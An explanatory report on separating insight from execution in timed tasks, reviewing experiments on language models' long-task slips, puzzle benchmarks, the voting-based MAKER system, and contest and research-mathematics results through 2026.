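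### Giving the idea away

The hint test replaces these estimates with a measurement. An evaluator randomly divides people with similar skills into two groups, gives one group the key idea, and times both. The groups must consist of different people because someone who already knows the idea can't be timed finding it. The average time without the hint minus the average time with it estimates the time spent finding the method.

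The table applies this to the migration, the puzzle and a third invented task that has both kinds of difficulty. In the third, the engineer has to work out why a report runs slowly and then rewrite fifteen database queries, at six minutes each. All the times are assumed.

| Task | Without the hint | With the hint | Share of time spent finding the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty-table migration | 240 minutes | 240 minutes | 0% |
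| Slow report | 240 minutes | 90 minutes | 63% |
| Puzzle | 240 minutes | 15 minutes | 94% |

The result depends on how much the hint reveals. If it contains the twenty lines of code, the solver doesn't have to find the idea or write the code, but a hint that is too vague still leaves her most of the idea to find. The hint should state the method in a sentence or two, and the evaluator should settle the wording before seeing any times. Even a good hint also assures the solver that the approach works, so part of the time saved may be time she would have spent checking alternatives.

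A correct hint may also fail to help. In the early 1980s the psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba gave people the clue that supposedly unlocked certain classic puzzles, and some people still could not solve them. Weisberg and Alba took this as evidence against insight as a special process. *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving* (Metcalfe and Wiebe, 1987) recounts the reply by Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson that such puzzles can require other work besides the insight. If people are still stuck after the first hint, an evaluator sorting tasks can therefore give another group the next idea as well and see whether the time falls again. A task that becomes quick only after three hints needed three ideas, or at least three pieces of information that the solvers lacked.

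People who don't finish distort the comparison most. Suppose the search for an idea has the same chance of success in every minute and would take four hours on average, but the evaluator stops everyone after four hours. About 63 of every 100 people will have found the idea, in an average of 100 minutes. An evaluator who averages only the successes, as METR's ratings do, would conclude that finding the idea takes 100 minutes instead of 240. Almost everyone given the hint finishes, so that group's average stays accurate, and the comparison makes the puzzle look much more like routine work than it is.

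The evaluator can correct this if she records how long the people who failed worked. The 100 people spend a total of about 253 hours, and dividing that by the 63 successes gives the true average of four hours. The correction assumes that the chance of success stays constant over time. It also fails if some people could never have found the idea, because counting their hours makes the idea seem slow to find rather than impossible for them.

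### Measuring the spread of human times

An evaluator who already has many timed attempts can learn something without giving hints. Suppose that a task has n similar steps and that each takes μ minutes on average, with a standard deviation of σ (a measure of how far individual times typically fall from the average). The average total is nμ. If the steps vary independently, their variances add, so the variance of the total is nσ² and its standard deviation is σ√n. The relative spread, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is therefore

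σ√n / nμ = (σ/μ) / √n

The relative spread of a task's total time is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, because slow steps and fast ones partly cancel. If a migration has 40 tables and each takes six minutes with a standard deviation of three, the whole job takes 240 minutes with a standard deviation of 19, a relative spread of 0.08.

A search for one idea has no separate steps whose fast and slow times can average out. If the chance of finding the idea stays at λ per minute, the chance of still searching after t minutes is e^(−λt). The average search time and its standard deviation are both 1/λ minutes, so the relative spread is 1, however hard the idea is to find. When the average is 240 minutes, one person in ten finds the idea within 25 minutes, half need less than 166 minutes, and one in ten needs more than nine hours.

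Tasks that combine the two fall in between. In the slow report, finding the cause takes 150 minutes on average and varies by about as much, while the fifteen queries together take 90 minutes and hardly vary. The relative spread of the total time is about 150/240, or 0.63, which is also the share of the time spent finding the cause. So when a task needs one idea and its execution is steady, the spread of times and the hint test should give the same answer, and an evaluator can check one against the other.

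Psychologists tried this kind of measurement long before anyone timed people to evaluate AI. Davis (1961), in *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving*, assumed that a puzzle consists of k equally difficult stages, each with a constant chance of completion at every moment. The standard deviation of the solving times, divided by their average, is then 1/√k, so one can estimate k by dividing the square of the average time by the variance. Davis gave students three word puzzles with a limit of twelve minutes each. The first asks how a prisoner escaped with a rope too short to reach the ground by dividing it in half and tying the halves together (he divided it lengthwise). The second is a convoluted sentence about which of several puzzles was harder, and the third asks for exactly 77 ounces of gold dust, using containers of other sizes.

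| Puzzle | Students who solved it | Relative spread | Stages estimated from the times | Stages judged by other students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope | 133 of 178 | 0.88 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Convoluted sentence | 89 of 177 | 0.58 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Gold dust | 71 of 163 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The rope puzzle, which depends on one idea, comes out close to a single stage. Students who had solved the puzzles but did not know the times also judged the number of stages. They ranked the three puzzles in the same order but counted one or more extra stages in each. This is encouraging for expert ratings as well, though the evidence comes from only three puzzles.

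The estimates in the table exclude reading time. Including it would make the rope puzzle appear to have 2.8 stages, because reading adds about a minute to everyone's time, which raises the average but not the spread. Anything else that takes everyone equally long, such as installing software, has the same effect, so an evaluator should subtract it before estimating the number of stages.

Metcalfe and Wiebe used the same three puzzles a generation later, with water in place of gold dust, and classed the rope puzzle as an insight problem and the other two as problems that people solve in increments. Their labels aren't fully independent evidence, since they chose their non-insight problems partly because earlier work had described them as having many steps. But they also tested the distinction in a new way, by asking solvers to mark every fifteen seconds, on a line from "cold" to "hot", how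 close they felt to a solution. On algebra exercises, the marks tended to move gradually towards "hot". On insight problems, they rose little until the answer arrived, as one would expect if solvers spent most of their time searching without visible progress. The average difference was clear but modest, and later research has not always found it. When participants in later research reported for themselves which solutions had come by insight, their warmth ratings did not differ between the two kinds.

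In their second experiment, 48 students ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they thought they were to solve each one. Their rankings predicted their results moderately well for algebra, with a correlation of 0.40, but hardly at all for insight problems, at 0.08. They expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%. The share of all the students who solved a problem predicted much better whether a given student would solve it, with a correlation of 0.77. Someone who has not yet solved a problem is therefore a poor judge of how much searching it will take, and an evaluator can judge better by counting how many of her colleagues solved it.

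The spread is also an imperfect measure, because the square-root rule requires the steps to vary independently, and an engineer who is slow on one table is probably slow on all of them. If people's general pace varies by 30%, the migration's relative spread is about 0.3 no matter how many tables it has, and Davis's formula would give about ten stages for forty tables. The evaluator can reduce this error by timing the same people on other routine work and adjusting for their pace.

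Time limits have the opposite effect because they cut off the long searches. The four-hour limit in the earlier example reduces the relative spread among successful solvers from 1 to 0.67, which looks like just over two stages. Under a very tight limit, the spread approaches 0.58, so a single search looks like three stages. This casts some doubt on the estimate of exactly three for the convoluted sentence. However, the students who failed it stopped after less than five minutes on average, so the limit probably cut off few of them. The gold-dust estimate of five is too high for a time limit to have produced it from a single search.

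The method also needs more data than most evaluators have. When the true relative spread is 1, an estimate from 25 people will typically be off by about 0.2, and an estimate from three or four people is useless. Davis had between 71 and 133 successful solvers per puzzle, far more than an evaluator can usually hire for a task that takes a day.

### Choosing and combining the methods

For most sets of tasks, expert ratings take less effort than the hint test, so experts can rate every task first. The evaluator can then run the hint test on a sample of perhaps ten and use the results to correct the ratings. If the experts' insight hours are half those measured by the hint test, she can double them for the remaining tasks. She should also set the cutoffs between kinds of task in advance. For example, she could count a task as execution if finding the method takes less than a fifth of the time,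 as insight if it takes more than four-fifths, and as mixed otherwise.

Disagreement between the methods is often informative. If people's times vary widely but a hint saves nothing, the cause may be differences in pace or background, or a step that sometimes goes badly wrong. Both measurements give the wrong result for the thousand-combination lock, which needs no insight. Its opening times are spread evenly between almost nothing and the maximum, which gives a relative spread of 0.58, and a solver who is told the combination finishes at once. But that hint supplies the answer, and a hint that gives only the method ("try them all") saves no time. An evaluator therefore has to ask an expert whether a known procedure would have found the same thing before counting the saved hours as insight.

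## When the method is supplied: experiments on long easy tasks

The hint test works on AI systems as well as people. If researchers give a model the complete method for a long task and it still fails, a missing idea can't be the cause. Since 2025, several teams have run such experiments on tasks in which every step is trivial. The models still failed once the tasks had enough steps.

### Keeping a running sum

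Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) run the cleanest version of this experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They give a model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they name one or more of the words, and the model has to look up the numbers, add them to a running total and report the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. Because the model is given both the knowledge it needs and the plan to follow, the experiment measures only how well it executes the steps.

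A step in this task is one lookup and one addition. A turn is one exchange with the model and may contain several steps. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model does a given step correctly, even if the total it started from was already wrong. Turn accuracy is the same measure for a whole turn. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. If the model reports 58 instead of 57 and then adds the next number correctly to 58, the second turn counts as correct, but the run counts as failed.

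The team first tested two families of open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma3, with one word per turn and no written reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far, so Qwen3-32B must have averaged about 95.5% or less. First-step accuracy slightly overstates the models' ability, because the total starts at zero and the first addition requires no arithmetic. But turn accuracy also kept falling as the runs went on.

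Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although the task requires no extra knowledge and smaller models were already near-perfect on the first step. A test of single steps would have missed most of this difference. The team also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers over long runs and at adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, and it declined faster on the full task. Models seem to have difficulty carrying a total forward while doing something else.

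### Errors that breed errors

Turn accuracy could fall because the text the model reads gets longer, or because that text contains the model's own mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect called self-conditioning. The team attributes this to training, which teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

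Making a model bigger helps it with long tasks but not with self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was correct, but they became less accurate as the share of errors in that record rose.

However, self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, because a run fails at its first mistake, and until then the record contains no mistakes to imitate. Self-conditioning matters for tasks in which an agent can fix a mistake and continue, like the table migration, because each mistake raises the chance of another before the agent has fixed the first.

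Thinking models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training by reward favours right answers over likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Cutting older turns out of the record did help ordinary models, but only because the task requires just the latest total. Asking models to recheck their previous answers had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking.

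Two papers from 2026 suggest that thinking gives less protection than this. *Contextual Drag* reports that a failed attempt in the context makes reasoning models more likely to make similar errors, even when the prompt labels the attempt as incorrect. The effect is largest in small open models and weaker in leading ones. One open model, GPT-OSS-20B, got worse as it repeatedly revised its own work. *Pigeonholing* measured accuracy drops of 10 to 42% after one earlier mistake and 24 to 62% after five.

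The results probably differ because the earlier mistakes relate differently to the current task. In the running sum, a wrong answer belongs to a previous turn, and the model can make the next update without checking the previous one. A failed draft is an attempt at the problem the model is still trying to solve, so the model may build on it. An agent that rereads its own broken repair is closer to the second case, so Sinha and colleagues' result is weak evidence that thinking would protect the agent from its earlier mistakes.

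### How many steps fit into one answer

The team then gave the models all the words at once and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table uses the pⁿ formula to estimate how rare slips must be for a model to handle a list that long.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Steps per uncorrected slip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 2,176 | about 9,800 |
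| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 432 | about 1,900 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 384 | about 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 120 | about 540 |

GPT-5's list is five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's, although their estimated accuracies per step are 99.99% and 99.95%. The order of Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 doesn't reliably show which is better, because the team ran each leading model only 20 to 50 times, which leaves a measured rate of 80% uncertain by six to nine percentage points.

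Written reasoning accounts for most of this range. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get beyond six steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the thinking counterpart of V3, managed more than 100. Thinking models may last longer partly because they correct mistakes along the way. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), they recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks where step-by-step computation helps. On LogiQA2, a logic test where shortcuts work well, ordinary models recovered more often.

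Sinha and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their experiments. They consider success on the running sum necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. A real agent chooses among many possible actions, some more error-prone than others, and may follow a correct plan that differs from the one it received. Their measure of task accuracy gives no credit for correcting a mistake. The results are for current models and might change with training on this particular task.

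The addition test is also limited because a model could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel, so a long list may not require a long sequence of steps. The team therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices (small grids of numbers), which are thought to have no such shortcut in general. No model could multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but models again got much further with it.

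These figures date from September 2025, and few studies have directly repeated the experiments on the leading models of 2026. The closest is *Think Fast* (2026), which tests models that must answer without written reasoning. The best of them can reliably follow a chain of facts for only five or six links. This task differs from the running sum, so the two limits aren't strictly comparable, but newer models evidently still depend on writing down intermediate results.

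### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Three months before the running-sum experiments, a team at Apple had drawn a much gloomier conclusion from long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could enlarge at will:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
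- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order.

Each model had to write out the full list of moves, and a simulator checked every one. Ordinary models matched or beat thinking models on the smallest puzzles. Thinking models did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on the largest. On Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Close to that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were far below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models do not develop reasoning that generalises beyond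 a certain complexity.

Arithmetic explains part of the collapse. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move is constant, each disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves one size 90% of the time would solve the next six sizes 81%, 66%, 43%, 19%, 3% and 0.1% of the time. This looks like a sudden breakdown on a graph, even though the model's error rate per move hasn't changed.

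The Apple team also ran a kind of hint test by putting the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. Models failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. This surprised the team, since devising a solution should take much more computation than following one, and they took it as further evidence of weak reasoning. A hint didn't help with the migration either, because the engineer already knew the method. The simplest explanation is that the models already had the method too. Sinha and colleagues argue this, noting that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they go wrong.

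The same test is less informative on Checker Jumping because the supplied algorithm is to try every possible move and backtrack from dead ends. The model still has to search for the solution, as would someone told to "try them all" on the thousand-combination lock.

### What the objections changed

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), is a short comment that Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. Its most damaging point was that the Apple team had scored models as failing on River Crossing puzzles that are impossible to solve, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, gives the general rule that a boat for two can bring at most three pairs across and a boat for three at most five, while a boat for four or more can handle any number. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped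 the larger cases, and they note that most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves.

Lawsen's objection about output limits held up less well. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but the models were failing at eight, which takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's comment had first assumed that models write out every intermediate list of moves. He corrected this and then argued that models cut their answers short by choice, citing one that wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. That may happen in some runs, but the moves listed before the model stopped would still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues instead found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

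Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded nearly every time, though he ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The experiment shows that models can state the method, but the program carries out all 32,767 moves. This result is consistent with Apple's test with the supplied algorithm, because models know the method for Tower of Hanoi but make mistakes while executing it.

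Shojaee and colleagues dispute that chance errors explain the failures. When they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, it still failed at eight disks. But with randomness it had succeeded only 18.2% of the time at that size, so a single fixed answer would probably fail anyway. A stronger point is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten. If every move carried the same risk, the number of disks shouldn't affect when the first mistake happens.

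*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a different test to support the explanation that models fail through slips. It shuffles the disks' labels to rule out memorised solutions and asks for only the first part of the ten-disk solution. Accuracy collapses as the requested part gets longer, and the curve fits what small accumulating errors would produce. A fitted curve alone can't prove the mechanism, as the debate over METR's data showed, but the evidence here is stronger because the size of the puzzle stays fixed and only the length of the answer changes.

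### Why counting moves misleads

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. If a slip were equally likely on each move in both puzzles, a model that succeeded 95% of the time over 31 moves would succeed 98% of the time over 11. Instead, its River Crossing answers went wrong as early as the fourth move.

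The number of moves measures how much work a puzzle takes once the solver has a method. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each next move, so a longer solution mostly means applying the rule more times. River Crossing offers several possible crossings at each point, and some that look sensible lead to an unsafe bank a few moves later. Lawsen makes a similar comparison with Blocks World, where the prompt called for the shortest solution. Finding the shortest solution is computationally much harder than finding any solution, though the simulator also accepted longer ones.

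The number of possibilities to search does not explain why River Crossing is hard. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 2²ⁿ⁺¹ arrangements of n pairs and a boat, including the unsafe ones, or 128 for three pairs. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 6,561. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models have seen few River Crossing solutions in training. If so, one model could have to search for a solution that another can recall.

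The early failure also doesn't show that River Crossing needs insight, since trying the 128 arrangements systematically would solve it. The models may have searched badly or misjudged which crossings were safe. Giving them a rule for choosing each crossing would distinguish these explanations, but the Apple team tested supplied algorithms only on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping.

### A million moves without an error

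If models fail at Tower of Hanoi only in execution, more reliable execution should be enough to solve it at any size. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a strategy. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The model returns its move and the new position, which go into the next call.

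Because no call contains the history, earlier errors can't accumulate in the text, and the error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew. But at about one error in 1,000 moves, the system would still make roughly a thousand errors on the way. MAKER therefore puts each move to a vote, asking the model again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and a single wrong answer with probability 1 − p, the right one wins with probability

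1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table applies this to an error rate of one in 1,000.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of choosing a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER completed the whole puzzle without a wrong move, using a lead of three and GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-thinking model from OpenAI. This took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million calls. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so doubling the number of moves a little more than doubles the cost. The choice of model affects the cost more. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 mini saved them thousands of dollars over the other commercial models they considered.

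Voting is inexpensive only if each call covers very few moves, because answers must match exactly to count as votes for the same thing. By the team's formula, if the model gets one move in 100 wrong, asking for ten moves per call instead of one would raise the cost by 9%. Asking for 1,000 would multiply it by about 23,000, because almost no answer would be entirely correct.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which was not quite true. Some moves repeatedly led to the same kind of mistake, and one took 18 votes to settle. MAKER reduces this problem by discarding any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers often come from reasoning that has gone wrong. The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten when answers ran beyond about 700 tokens.

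Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, found that majority voting barely helped models keep a running sum correct for longer. In their test, the votes at each turn came from one model reading the same long record, so they probably shared many errors. In MAKER, each vote comes from a short prompt, and different votes rarely contain the same mistake. *LEAD* (2026), which studies puzzles with a trivial or supplied plan, also concludes that a model needs to split a long task into parts to execute it stably.

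### What someone has to provide first

Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separate insight from execution and supply all the insight themselves. Their prompt includes the strategy, though models usually propose the same one when asked. The researchers also decide what counts as one step and what information each call needs. They could measure the error rate beforehand on a sample of moves, because the strategy determines the correct answer to each one.

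Voting also works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and a lead of ten lowers it to 2%. Voting therefore removes occasional slips but makes a consistent misunderstanding more likely to win. On the engineer's puzzle, a system without the idea would keep returning to the same plausible approach, and voting would mostly confirm it.

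In a preliminary experiment, the team let agents divide the task themselves and vote on the proposed divisions. The agents were always correct when multiplying two five-digit numbers and correct 95% of the time with two six-digit numbers. Letting agents divide the task removes some of the preparation, but long multiplication is a procedure that appears many times in any model's training data.

In the migration, giving each table to a fresh call and voting on the result could remove most slips if every call received the same decision about how to number customers. Someone must notice that this decision is needed before the work is divided. The tables may also differ in difficulty. If 39 of them each succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds half the time, the whole migration succeeds 48% of the time, and executing the 39 perfectly would raise that only to 50%.

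Fresh calls are also possible only when a short description can hold everything the next step depends on. The running sum needs one number, and Tower of Hanoi needs the positions of the disks. But debugging a complex system depends on knowing what has already been tried, so deleting the history to prevent self-conditioning would remove information the task requires.

These experiments are strong evidence that a model can have the method for a long task and still fail, and that it can finish much longer tasks if it makes fewer slips or corrects them better. They provide no comparable evidence about whether a model can find a method. For example, GPT-5's 2,176 additions don't show whether it would find the idea behind the engineer's twenty lines of code.

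## When the idea must be found: evidence from contests and research mathematics

Many programming contest problems, like the engineer's puzzle, have solutions that are short to write but hard to find. An automatic judge accepts a contestant's program only if it passes a set of hidden tests within a time limit. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used such problems for the first detailed test of which part of the work language models get wrong.

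### What contest medallists found in 2025

The team collected 584 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts frequent contests, and from the main international contests for school and university students. They saved each problem before any solutions appeared online, to reduce the risk that models had already seen the answers. Contest medallists then labelled the problems by what makes them hard:

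- A knowledge-heavy problem needs a known technique, often a long piece of code that contestants prepare in advance. After that, the main challenge is to write a correct and fast program.
- A logic-heavy problem needs a careful derivation over many steps.
- An observation-heavy problem needs one concise insight, after which the program is short.

The Colouring Game is one observation-heavy example. Alice and Bob take turns on a row of red and blue cells. Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same, but at least one of his cells must be blue. The first player who cannot move loses. The program has one second to find the winner for a row of up to 500,000 cells.

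If one colour has more cells, the player with that colour wins. If the numbers are equal, only the stretches in which red and blue alternate matter. The Sprague–Grundy theorem, a standard result about games, assigns a value to each stretch and provides a rule for combining the values to find the winner. But each value depends on those of all shorter stretches, so working up to a length of 500,000 would take around 100 billion operations. A contestant can avoid this by computing the values for short stretches and noticing that they repeat every 34 lengths from a length of about 100. The solution then takes only about twenty lines of code.

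Zheng and colleagues gave twenty models one attempt at each problem. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. No model solved any of the hard problems, which more than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve.

The zero scores on hard problems are weaker evidence about insight than they seem. Codeforces rates problems and contestants on the same Elo scale, where a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with her own rating. Hard problems are rated above 3000, and o4-mini-high's overall rating was 2116. The standard Elo formula gives any contestant with that rating, human or model, about a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000.

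The differences between labels are more informative, because the ratings take each problem's difficulty into account. Most models were rated below 1,500 on game theory and several other observation-heavy types, far below their ratings on knowledge-heavy and logic-heavy types. People's ratings varied less across types. Part of the gap may come from the models' wide knowledge, because a problem that needs a technique students take months to learn is hard for people but not for a model that has read many programs using it. But written reasoning, which helped greatly with the running sum, also did little for observation-heavy problems. DeepSeek-R1 was rated nearly 1,400 points above its non-thinking counterpart in combinatorics but only slightly above it in game theory, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly worse with reasoning than without it.

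The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with 125 by people of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm and 25 fewer in its implementation. They also failed the sample tests printed with the problem in 45 more cases than the people's programs did. People can run those tests before they submit, but o3-mini couldn't run code. Being unable to run code matters for the Colouring Game too. A contestant can find the repeating pattern by printing a table of values, but a model without tools would have to work out well over a hundred values by hand.

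Some weaknesses on observation-heavy problems had causes other than a missing idea. The medallists classed case work as observation-heavy, although it mostly requires care in listing every case and treating each one correctly. Every model except o4-mini-high had a rating below 1500 on case work, often because the models overlooked unusual inputs.

Allowing ten attempts per problem also raised o4-mini's rating at its medium setting from 1793 to 2334. Three of the five problem types that improved most were game theory, greedy problems (in which the program always takes the best immediate option) and case work. Zheng and colleagues say a model can often solve these by guessing a rule and trying it. For some problems, then, the model could guess the right idea, and the judge confirmed it. Even with ten attempts, the model solved none of the problems in the hard tier.

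### From olympiad gold to research problems

These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and mathematics contests show how quickly such results have become outdated. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets school students six problems that require written proofs. Yang-Hui He (2026) writes in *Calabi-Yau at 50* that Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points in 2024, a silver-medal standard, and 35 in 2025, a gold-medal standard. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that OpenAI's model also solved five of the six problems in 2025.

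Epoch AI placed problems from several 2025 contests on a ten-point difficulty scale and found two kinds of failure. Although GPT-5 scored only 69% at level 6, it solved every problem at least once in four attempts, so it was capable of solving them but unreliable. At level 9, no model had solved either of the two 2025 problems, one of which was the olympiad problem that the gold-medal systems failed to solve. Epoch AI also gave the public version of Google's Deep Think ten attempts at each of two hard problems from the 2024 olympiad, and all twenty failed. The failures in the middle of the scale resemble those of agent A from the discussion of success curves, which fails by chance. Those at the top resemble the failures of agent B, which cannot do certain tasks at all, though the evidence for this comes from very few problems.

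Scores on FrontierMath rose even faster. When Besiroglu and colleagues introduced it in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of its problems. Epoch AI later added Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. According to Yang-Hui He, scores on Tier 4 were indistinguishable from zero in April 2025, and the best score was about 10% by October. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached 90%, and OpenAI's latest models scored slightly higher.

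On a Tier 4 problem, a model can't submit one guess after another and learn from the grader's responses, as it can with a contest judge. The answer is a single exact number, usually too long to guess. The model can write programs to test parts of its reasoning. It doesn't have to prove anything, so a pattern found by experiment may be enough.

The writer of a Tier 4 problem has to know the answer, so existing methods can reach it, but open problems have no such guarantee. Yang-Hui He, who helped write Tier 4, therefore goes too far when he concludes that AI can now solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. Epoch AI has also collected 49 open problems, and he reports that by autumn 2026 AI systems had solved five of them alone and another five together with people.

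### Sixty-eight open problems

A stricter test uses problems by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed many hundreds of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 of his conjectures, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have merited a paper in a leading journal.

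A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so a persuasive but wrong argument gets no credit. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. In the first run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

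Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. It solved five conjectures at least once, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The last column of the table gives their first impressions of the proofs.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | The argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | Essentially the same both times |
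| 74: colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Three distinct arguments |
| 126: primes that divide the sums of pairs of numbers | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Three distinct arguments |
| 548: trees in networks with many links | 1 of 3 | $363 | Short and elegant |
| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | 1 of 3 | $617 | The most difficult of the five |

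Astra solved two of the problems every time and failed at most of the others every time. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, and all of them failed. If its average chance had been 2% per attempt, it would have had a 97% chance of solving at least one. So at these budgets, more attempts of the same kind would probably have helped little on most of the set.

But failing this test does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the idea, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier Erdős problem whose proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and later 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. A model could have the idea for one of the 68 conjectures and still run out of money while formalising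 it.

By October 29, the count had risen to 17 of the 68 problems solved by AI systems or people, many of them in a single release by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). So when one model could not find an idea in August, another model could sometimes find it two months later.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI made that release on October 6. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about one in eleven of the problems. This estimate is rough because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

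Some manuscripts have been checked more thoroughly than others. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many results and acknowledged that the others may contain errors. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but has not endorsed the findings. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the day after publication, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to the article, the emerging view among mathematicians is that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal, the field's most famous prize, to claims that are wrong.

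When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in August, all with Lean proofs, SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success.

### Recall of known results

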